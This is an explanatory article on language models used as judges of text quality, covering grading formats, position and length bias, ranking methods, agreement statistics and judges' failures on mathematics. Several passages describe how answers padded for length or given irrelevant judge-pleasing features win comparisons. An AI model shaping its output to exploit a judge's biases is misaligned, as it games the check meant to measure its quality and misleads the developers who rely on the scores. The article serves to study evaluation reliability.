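# Language models as judges of text quality: how reliable pairwise grading is and how it can be gamed

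## How a language model compares two texts

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) to assess the quality of writing, usually another model's. A model in this role is called a *judge*. It may pick the better of two answers to a question or score a single answer. Developers use these judgments to rank models and to check whether a change to a product improved its answers. They also use them as the reward in training, so a flaw in the judge can lead to a flaw in the models it grades.

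### Why older scoring methods fell short

Using language models as judges became widespread in 2023, when chatbots had begun to write long, free-form answers. The standard automatic metrics, BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count how many words and short phrases an output shares with a reference text. This works tolerably when there are only a few good outputs, but poorly for a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", where two excellent posts may share hardly any phrases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Newer metrics that compare meaning rather than exact words have much the same problem. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover all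 the valid answers.

Multiple-choice exams avoid the problem because they have no free-form answers, but they don't measure what users care about. Zheng and colleagues observed that these exams could not effectively distinguish chatbots from the base models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the chatbots.

Having people rate open-ended answers is slow and expensive. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark described below, 1,000 comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and took about ten hours. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did the same number for $13.60 in 24 minutes, and the open model Llama 3 70B cost only 40 cents. A team that wants to test every new version of a model usually can't afford crowd workers, but it can afford a language model as the judge.

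### Three ways to ask

Zheng and colleagues described three grading formats, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists as the common ones. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge gets one question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, which many papers call pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10. *Reference-guided grading* adds a reference solution to the prompt and can be combined with either of the other formats.

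In a pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes for their public website for a similar reason, because they could not hold thousands of human visitors to one grading scale. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows quickly. With n models there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950, and the judge has to work through every question for each pair. *SCAN* (2025) rejects pairwise comparison for this reason, while acknowledging that it usually gives more reliable results. The common solution is to compare every model with one fixed reference model, which reduces the work for 100 models to 100 comparisons per question.

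Single-answer grading scales just as well and gives each answer an absolute score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematics, lists educational feedback and rubric-based grading among the tasks that need such a score. But a judge may give the same score to two answers that differ slightly in quality, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

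Pairwise comparison can be less reliable than absolute scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker answers irrelevant features that judges tend to like. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. A plausible reason is that putting two answers side by side makes every visible difference stand out, including the ones that don't matter. So the advantage of pairwise comparison probably holds best when nobody has shaped the answers to appeal to the judge.

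Reference-guided grading is meant for questions with a checkable answer. Zheng and colleagues introduced it after they saw GPT-4 accept wrong answers to mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. They had the judge solve the problem alone first, then pasted that solution into the grading prompt. A travel blog post has no such solution, and a wrong reference will mislead the judge.

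### One comparison, step by step

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two models answer a question about business etiquette in Japan. One is GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and the other is Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Both answers are bulleted lists that cover mostly the same topics (greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts, dining).

A short program builds the judge's prompt from a template, which has these parts:

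1. The task: act as an impartial judge and pick the assistant that follows the instructions and answers the question better.
2. The criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.
3. Some warnings: ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.
4. The procedure: compare the answers and write a short explanation before the verdict.
5. The verdict format: the letter A, B or, for a tie, C, inside double square brackets.
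6. The material: the question, then one answer in the slot for "Assistant A" and the other in the slot for "Assistant B", with markers at the start and end of each.

The slots carry no model names, so the judge can assess only the text. Its verdict depends heavily on the criteria it is given. This template rewards "depth" and "level of detail" but tells the judge to disregard length, and those instructions are hard to reconcile. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a later benchmark whose template asks for conciseness instead and has the judge write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the other two. The same two answers could easily get different verdicts under the two templates, even if both judges worked correctly.

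A program then has to extract the verdict, most simply by searching the judge's reply for the bracketed letter. This fails when the reply doesn't follow the format, which often happened with smaller models in the experiments of *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). Recent set-ups are stricter. For example, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) forces the reply into a fixed structure with one field for A, B or TIE and another for the judge's confidence.

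The other method uses the judge's probabilities instead of a written verdict. Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose the judge assigns 0.72 to the token that stands for the first answer and 0.18 to the token for the second. The preference for the first answer is then 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. A written verdict would record only that the first answer won, but this number also shows how strong the preference was, so a 0.51 no longer counts the same as a 0.99.

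In the etiquette example, GPT-4 chose the GPT-3.5 answer when that answer came first, describing it as more detailed and better organized. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 chose the Vicuna answer and described that one as more detailed. Each explanation seems plausible on its own, but the reversal shows *position bias*, a tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. The bias appeared even though the template includes a warning against it.

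The standard remedy is the *order swap*, which runs every comparison twice, once in each order, and awards a win only if the same answer wins both times. Conflicting verdicts count as a tie, as in the etiquette question. This cautious rule doubles the number of comparisons. A tie can mean either that the judge found the answers equal or that its verdict depended on the order, and readers of a results table with many ties need to know which kind they are. Another option is to run each comparison once, in a random order. Over hundreds of questions, the bias then roughly cancels out of the average, though any single verdict may still be due to the order.

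### From verdicts to rankings

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed reference model. A tie usually counts as half a win, so a model with 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 60%. If the judge returns probabilities, the win rate is their average. A model compared with itself scores 50% by construction.

A win rate means little without the name of the reference model. On the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. On the second version, which has the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as its reference, GPT-4 won 23.6%. (The judge changed between versions too, but the tougher opponent is surely most of the difference.)

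When models meet many different rivals, the usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that gives each model i a single positive strength s_i:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

In an invented example, three models, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, 30 times per pair. A fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. For the results below, these are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

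| Pair | Observed result | Chance of a win for the stronger model | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 22–8 | 4/(4+2) = 67% | 20–10 |
| B against C | 22–8 | 2/(2+1) = 67% | 20–10 |
| A against C | 22–8 | 4/(4+1) = 80% | 24–6 |

At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which makes the result easy to check. The formula predicts 20 + 24 = 44 wins for A, and A won 22 + 22 = 44. The individual pairs don't match exactly because the formula fits all the results with three numbers on one scale. If A beats B and B beats C, it predicts that A will beat C by a wider margin, whatever the actual results between A and C. If C had beaten A by 22 to 8, each model would have 30 wins and the formula would rate all three as equal, even though every pairing was lopsided.

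Only the ratios between strengths matter, so leaderboards can choose a convenient scale. Most use one that resembles Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, model A's two-to-one odds over B equal a lead of about 120 points. Gaps at the top are much smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of one such leaderboard, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in early September 2026 with 1507 points, give or take 5, and every model in the top ten at 1492 or above. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of decisive votes. The second-place model had 1505 points, well within the margin of error, and the digest advises readers to treat such gaps as ties.

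### The benchmarks and the human votes behind them

Three automatic benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 appear often in research on judges. Their default judges are now old, but much of what researchers know about judging comes from them.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The usual MT-Bench score is GPT-4's average grade out of 10 across all 160 turns, though Zheng and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison.

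AlpacaEval 2.0 uses 805 instructions that represent what people typed into a public chatbot demo. GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers and judges other models' answers against them. A model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the reference. The current version corrects this rate for answer length.

Arena-Hard-Auto, from Li and colleagues, has 500 difficult prompts that an automatic filter selected from 200,000 real user queries. The judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 twice, once in each order, on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". This gives 1,000 verdicts per model, which a Bradley-Terry fit turns into a ranking.

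These benchmarks are measured against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models picked by the platform. The visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site, now called Arena, started in 2023 as a university research project and had collected 240,000 votes by January 2024. In June 2026 it counted more than 82 million (Arena, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service for AI companies had by then reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

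Designers of automatic benchmarks typically check a benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with the Arena's. This is a reasonable test of whether a judge can stand in for Arena voters, but it doesn't show whether the voters are right. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard", since internet users may respond more to surface features than to qualities such as factual accuracy.

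### What people use the verdicts for

Public leaderboards are the most visible use of judges, but probably not the most important. Companies use judges to compare a new version of a model or product with the old one. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends AlpacaEval for quick checks like this during development, but advises against relying on it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. Some systems also use a judge while answering requests. They generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

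Developers also use judges to train language models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model writes several answers, a judge compares them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the one the judge preferred.

How far to trust a judge in any of these roles depends on whether it agrees with people, whether it picks the correct answer where there is one, whether it gives the same verdict when someone repeats the query or swaps the order, and whether its verdict still tracks quality once someone is optimizing against it. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, AlpacaEval's developers tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It matched the majority of crowd workers on 62.2% of items, compared with 65.7% for a single crowd worker. The rule gives the same verdict however often the query is repeated and whichever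 answer comes first, but it doesn't check facts, and anyone can win by padding an answer.

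## How often judges agree with people

Most teams validate a judge by having people grade some of the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. In the best-known result, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human graders about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the graders agreed with each other. That figure is correct but excludes more than a third of the votes, and a similar omission has caused confusion about newer judges.

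### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. On average, two raters who flip coins to choose between A and B will match on half of the items, and two who pick at random among A, B and tie will match on a third.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

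Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at the rates they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person labels 100 comparisons as 40 A, 40 B and 20 ties, while a judge labels the same comparisons as 45 A, 45 B and 10 ties. The agreement expected by chance is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over the three labels: 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.38. If the two match on 70 comparisons, kappa is (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.52.

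Chance agreement is lowest when raters use all the labels equally often, and it rises as one label becomes more common. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk predictions, gives an extreme example. Its judge labeled 105 model responses by whether each contained a faithful description, and it matched the researchers' labels on 102 of them, or 97%. But it labeled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies that the researchers found. Chance agreement is then also 102/105, so kappa is exactly 0. Three inaccuracies are too few to prove that the judge is bad, but the 97% agreement is no evidence that it can spot an inaccuracy.

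### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the MT-Bench questions from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model without chat training. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Each person judged at least 20 questions, for a total of about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders.

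Agreement here means the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person, or two different randomly chosen people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows the results, with the number of votes in parentheses.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, with ties | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) |
| First turn, without ties | 85% (859) | 81% (479) |
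| Second turn, with ties | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) |
| Second turn, without ties | 85% (864) | 82% (474) |

The widely cited 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people covers only the votes where both picked a winner. On the first turn, these were 859 of 1,343 votes.

These counts also show how badly the two sides matched on ties. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person agreed on about 886 first-turn votes. About 730 of those matches came from the 859 votes with two clear winners. That leaves about 156 matches among the other 484 votes, or roughly a third. People had the same trouble with each other: when at least one of two people called a tie, the other agreed only about 27% of the time. (By the same arithmetic, about a fifth of all the human votes were ties.)

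This is probably partly because a tie meant different things for people and for GPT-4. The instructions asked people to use the tie button sparingly, while many of GPT-4's ties were cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers.

Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better than they are. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, with two weaker judges alongside GPT-4. Without ties, GPT-4 matched the voters 87% of the time, Claude v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, so the three look almost equally good. With ties, GPT-4 scored 64% and the other two 53% and 54%. The weaker judges more often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and the figures without ties exclude those comparisons.

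Average agreement also depends on which models are compared. Among votes without ties, agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and rose to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, whose answers are easy to tell apart. A team comparing two versions of its own product should expect agreement much closer to 70%.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's verdict and explanation. People called the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have included valid points that people had missed, or a fluent explanation may be persuasive whether or not it is right. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a control group that saw an equally fluent case for the opposite verdict.

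### Twenty-one newer judges

The largest test of newer judges on the same votes comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They evaluated 21 models from nine providers, from 2024 models such as GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The judges worked through three datasets:

- 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, with votes from the human experts
- 350 items from JudgeBench, where the label says which answer is objectively correct
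- 2,981 items from RewardBench, each a pair of one preferred and one rejected answer

The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the labels on all three datasets. On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, they also had most of the judges repeat each comparison three to five times in both orders. In a separate audit on MT-Bench, they checked whether the judges favored a position or longer answers. In total, they made 118 runs and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. Every judge got the same prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may understate what some of these judges can do.

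On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people ranged from 79% for GPT-5.4-mini to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kappa ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and argue that 85% sounds impressive only because raw agreement counts matches that occur by chance.

The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since the labels are A, B and tie. Then 85% raw agreement gives

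$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.78$$

and not the roughly 0.48 that they state. Even if there were only two labels and chance agreement were 50%, kappa would still be 0.70. To get from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% to its kappa of 0.51, chance agreement would have to be 69%. For that, the judge and the people would both have to give the same label to about four fifths of the items, which can't happen if the labels are balanced.

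A better explanation, based on the paper's definitions, may be that raw agreement and kappa cover different sets of comparisons. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on items that people did not call a tie, but they appear to calculate kappa on all items.

A rough calculation suggests that ties account for most of the gap. Suppose people called a fifth of the comparisons ties, as in the 2023 counts, and GPT-5.4-mini called none. It matched people on 79% of the remaining four fifths, so it would have matched them on 63% of all items. Chance agreement would be 40%, because the judge always picks A or B and people pick each of these 40% of the time. Kappa would then be (0.63 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.38, which is what Norman and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives 0.47, close to the measured 0.48. These judges surely declared a few ties, so the calculation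 is only approximate.

RewardBench provides another check because its labels contain no ties. On that benchmark, chance correction alone should put Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa about 4 points below its raw agreement. The measured gap is 6 points, compared with 34 on MT-Bench.

The recommendation to report kappa is still sensible. The low values on MT-Bench mean that judges usually pick the same winner as people when people have a preference, but are bad at recognizing when people have none. They don't mean that nearly half of a judge's agreement with people is luck.

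Scores on MT-Bench have also changed little. GPT-4 reached 85% in 2023, and so did the best judges of early 2026. The measures differ slightly (Norman and colleagues seem to count a judge's tie as a miss when people picked a winner, while Zheng and colleagues left such votes out), but not enough to hide much progress. On JudgeBench, by contrast, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, with several of the newest models at the top. The newer judges therefore do seem to be better, but MT-Bench can't measure the improvement, probably because people disagree with each other, which limits how high any judge can score.

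### Agreement on other tasks

Ties also cause problems outside MT-Bench. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges compare answers on separate criteria such as safety, truthfulness and naturalness. Most human labels for safety and truthfulness are ties, since two ordinary answers are usually both safe. A baseline that always gives the most common label scored 66.0%, and only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat it, with 68.8%. On safety in Yoruba, three older judges matched people 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner. The best judge also varied with the language and the criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 12 combinations, and eight other judges, some of them very small, led in the rest.

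Judges do much better with a narrow question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior by AI systems, the judge decides whether a response breaks one specific rule. It agreed with six human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The judge's raw agreement is only slightly higher than the best results on MT-Bench, but its kappa is far higher, as one would expect when both are calculated from the same items.

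In at least one expert domain, judges also agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses judges to assess attempts to discover scientific laws, for instance whether a submission is valid and whether it shows signs of memorization. On three tightly defined criteria, the judges' agreement with the combined labels of five experts reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.84. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91.

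Results are weaker when the question is simply which piece of work is better. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, experts reviewed 32 comparisons without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They agreed with it on 23, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

More recent judges had somewhat better results on 3D scenes, though these results are weaker evidence of how well they judge text. *BlenderWorld* (2026) compared judges with the majority of three human reviewers on 147 pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the majority on 83% of pairs, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 78% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 77%. As in 2023, agreement was lower when the two items were close in quality.

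Judges matched people least often on a question of taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether judges pick the same answer as people when shown two chatbot answers containing advertising. Eight judges agreed with each other 69% to 73% of the time, but their majority vote matched the human label only about half the time. The judges evidently have a common preference about advertising that people don't share, so agreement among judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people.

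Agreement between model judges and people normally varies widely. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human labels and found that agreement depended heavily on the property being judged, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A judge's score on MT-Bench is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will judge legal summaries, for example, and a team with a new task will need to collect some human labels for it.

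### Single verdicts and rankings

A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models correctly. The clearest evidence comes from AlpacaEval, whose developers collected votes from four crowd workers on each of about 650 instructions. They compared each worker with the majority of the other three, and tested the judges the same way. They then ranked nine models by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

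| Judge | Matches the human majority | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | 1.00 (by definition) |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.93 |
| Rule: always pick the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority on almost a third of the items, but its ranking of the models was nearly identical to the human one. ChatGPT agreed with the majority on fewer items than the length rule did, but its ranking was much closer to the human one.

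The difference lies in the kind of errors. Suppose a judge makes the correct choice with probability a, whichever model wrote the better answer. If people prefer a model's answers in a share w of comparisons, the judge will report a win rate of

$$a\,w + (1-a)(1-w) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,w$$

If a judge is right 69% of the time, a model with a true win rate of w appears to have a win rate of 0.31 + 0.38w. A true win rate of 70% therefore appears as 57.6%, while 50% stays at 50%. The errors move every win rate toward 50% but don't change the models' ranking.

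At this accuracy, a true gap of 20 points between two models shows up as only 7.6 points in the judge's results, and a gap of 5 points shows up as 1.9. With the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, chance can move a win rate by about 3.5 points either way. So the judge can separate a good model from a mediocre one, but it will often put two similar models in the wrong order. It needs about seven times as many questions to separate them as reliably as a perfect judge would.

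More questions don't help if the judge's errors favor one model. For example, people might prefer model X to the reference in 48% of comparisons and model Y in 52%, while the judge always agrees with them except that it turns one in ten of X's losses into wins. X's measured win rate is then 48 + 5.2 = 53.2%. This judge matches people on about 95% of X's comparisons and all of Y's, but it would still rank X above Y after a million questions. The length rule fails in the same way because it favors whichever models write the longest answers.

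AlpacaEval also measured how much of the disagreement was stable. A single crowd worker differed from the majority of the others on 34% of items, while a single GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of GPT-4's other verdicts on only 15%. But even the most common of four GPT-4 verdicts differed from the human majority on 28% of items. Asking more people helps because their deviations are largely individual noise, but asking GPT-4 again doesn't help much because most of its disagreements with people recur. GPT-4's ranking of the models still agreed well with the human ranking because those disagreements happened not to favor particular models very strongly. That may not hold for a new set of models, and AlpacaEval's documentation warns that a correlation over nine models is not very reliable.

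In a somewhat larger check, LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, compared the results of Arena-Hard-Auto with the human ranking of 20 top models and reported 89.1% agreement. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 85% from MT-Bench because it measures how well two rankings match, and the judge could reach it even with many wrong verdicts on individual answers.

Recent judges show the same pattern when compared with each other. In *CodeHOI* (2026), where models write code for 3D scenes of hands handling objects, any two of the four judges preferred the same result on 68% to 84% of pairs, but all four ranked the model families in the same order. This suggests that random errors had little effect on the ranking, but comparing the judges with each other would not reveal a bias they all share.

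A judge is accurate enough for a leaderboard if its averages are right, but best-of-n selection depends on its individual verdicts. A high ranking correlation is weak evidence that those verdicts are reliable.

### When people disagree with each other

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 may be better than people at predicting human preferences, but this comparison favors GPT-4. As Zheng and colleagues point out in their appendix, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sides with the majority will therefore score higher than the average person, even though the people in the majority voted the same way it did.

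A better yardstick is how often the majority verdict matches individual people's votes, since no single verdict can match more of them. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the majority verdict matched 90% of votes when ties were excluded and 81% when they were included. GPT-4 came close to this limit without ties, at 85%, but fell well short of it with ties, at 66%.

The limit also follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that on every question a share q of people prefers the more popular answer. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while the best possible judge agrees with a random person with probability q. If two people agree 81% of the time, q is about 0.89. The limit is a little lower if some questions are more divisive than others. That 89% limit is close to the 90% that Zheng and colleagues measured, and it would explain why three years of better models have barely raised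 the score on MT-Bench, since there was almost no room left above 85%.

People disagree far more often when the answers are of similar quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate-level annotators compare answers to a sample of 50 questions from Sage, their test suite for judges. Each question had six answers, which came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from one capable model in the hard set. The annotators gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. They spent an average of 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison and 10.4 minutes on a hard one, so haste probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

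Feng and colleagues present these figures as the inconsistency of human judgment, next to figures for how often a model contradicts itself. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so the human figures measure disagreement between people, not how often one person would change their mind. The two sets of figures therefore aren't directly comparable. The human figures do show that a single human label is an unreliable standard for hard pairs. This matters especially in training, where judges often compare several answers from the same model.

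Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because an item can have more than one reasonable rating. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. If six people out of ten prefer a brief answer and four prefer a thorough one, a majority label counts the four as wrong. Guerdan and colleagues show that the way researchers combine human ratings, and the agreement measure they choose, can change which judge appears to be best and what the researchers conclude about the models under evaluation.

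*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges outperform people on the items that people dispute, using texts from software engineering. The study reanalyzed scores for 1,163 code summaries with three human ratings each, 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) with six ratings each, and 124 code samples with nine ratings each. The raters often disagreed. For nearly half of the commit messages, the six ratings spanned at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

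He and colleagues found that two features of the usual method make judges look better than they are. First, the method compares the judge's score with the median of several ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compares each person's score with those of other individuals. Second, when researchers select items on which people disagreed, they guarantee low agreement among those people, but the selection doesn't depend on the judge's scores.

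To correct for the first problem, He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other raters, much as AlpacaEval's developers did. The best judge from each original study then scored below the human baseline overall. To test for the second problem, they put a person in the judge's role and left that person's ratings out of the selection. This person also seemed to outperform the panel on disputed code summaries, as GPT-4 Turbo had, so the model's apparent advantage doesn't show that it was better than a person. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges. These results come from ratings of single texts and may not fully carry over to pairwise comparison, but both problems can arise there too.

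In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the judges agreed with the majority of human annotators more often than pairs of annotators agreed with each other, though the paper warns that the comparison is not symmetric. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall agreement. The selected judge's remaining disagreements arose because it graded against the exact wording of the evaluation instructions, while the annotators thought about what would be useful in practice. A clearer rubric could probably fix some of these disagreements, but it won't help where people have different tastes.

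A judge can agree poorly with people even when the people agree with each other. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from a very small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores were unusually close, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two people. Two small open judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score. Their scores were off by 28 and 19 points on average, mostly because they were too high. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's best judges. But without nine human scores for each answer, readers could easily have blamed the poor results on the subjectivity of the task.

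## Whether judges pick the correct answer

When a question has a correct answer, a judge should be tested on whether it picks that answer rather than on whether it agrees with people. People make mistakes, and a judge that predicts their preferences perfectly will repeat those mistakes.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred a wrong answer that showed its working to a correct one that didn't. The question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer gave only the number 19. The wrong one worked through two cases, correctly concluded that x lies between −15 and 5, and listed the integers from −14 to 4, but counted 20 of them. Many readers would also prefer the wrong answer, which explains every step and makes a mistake only at the last one.

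*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the answer "1+1=2" is true but should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but does address the question. A well-written paragraph that answers "Barcelona" should in turn lose to the single word "Madrid". Crowd workers often can't keep to this order on hard questions, because style is easy to see, while checking a proof or a program takes time and expertise.

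### How wrong answers mislead the judge

The integer question comes from an experiment on ten mathematics questions. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from two weak models in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the standard template and 6 times when told to solve the problem itself before grading. With reference-guided grading, where the prompt includes GPT-4's own solution from a separate query, it failed 3 times. With so few questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 probably isn't.

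In one example, GPT-4 graded two answers to a question about the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Both answers, $115 and $295, were wrong. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but then wrote that they add up to $295 and judged that answer correct. When the researchers gave it the same question without the two answers, it got the correct total of $280.

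This probably happens because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including the answers it is grading. Once "$295" is in the prompt, it becomes a likely way to finish the sum. Telling the judge to work independently doesn't remove that text. In the integer example, GPT-4 was given this instruction, but the solution it produced was an exact copy of the wrong derivation. Having the judge solve the problem in a separate query works better because that prompt contains no wrong answer to copy, but it only helps if the judge can solve the problem.

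### Pairs with one correct answer

JudgeBench tests this ability on a larger scale. Tan and colleagues built its 350 pairs as follows:

1. They collected hard questions with known answers: college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
3. An automatic checker and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, each marked the answers. The researchers dropped answers on which the two disagreed, which were mostly correct solutions in the wrong format.
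4. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

One model wrote both answers, so they are similar in style, and the judge can't simply favor the better writer. The errors also tend to be subtle, because they are real mistakes by a strong model of the time.

The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as barely better than random guessing, which is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. It would reach 50% only if it repeated its first guess when the order was switched. When Norman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same pairs with one verdict per pair,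 it scored only 67%, where random guessing would score 50%.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. Under the strict rule, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% at its low reasoning setting and 81% at its high setting, where it got all 42 programming pairs right.

### Choosing a judge

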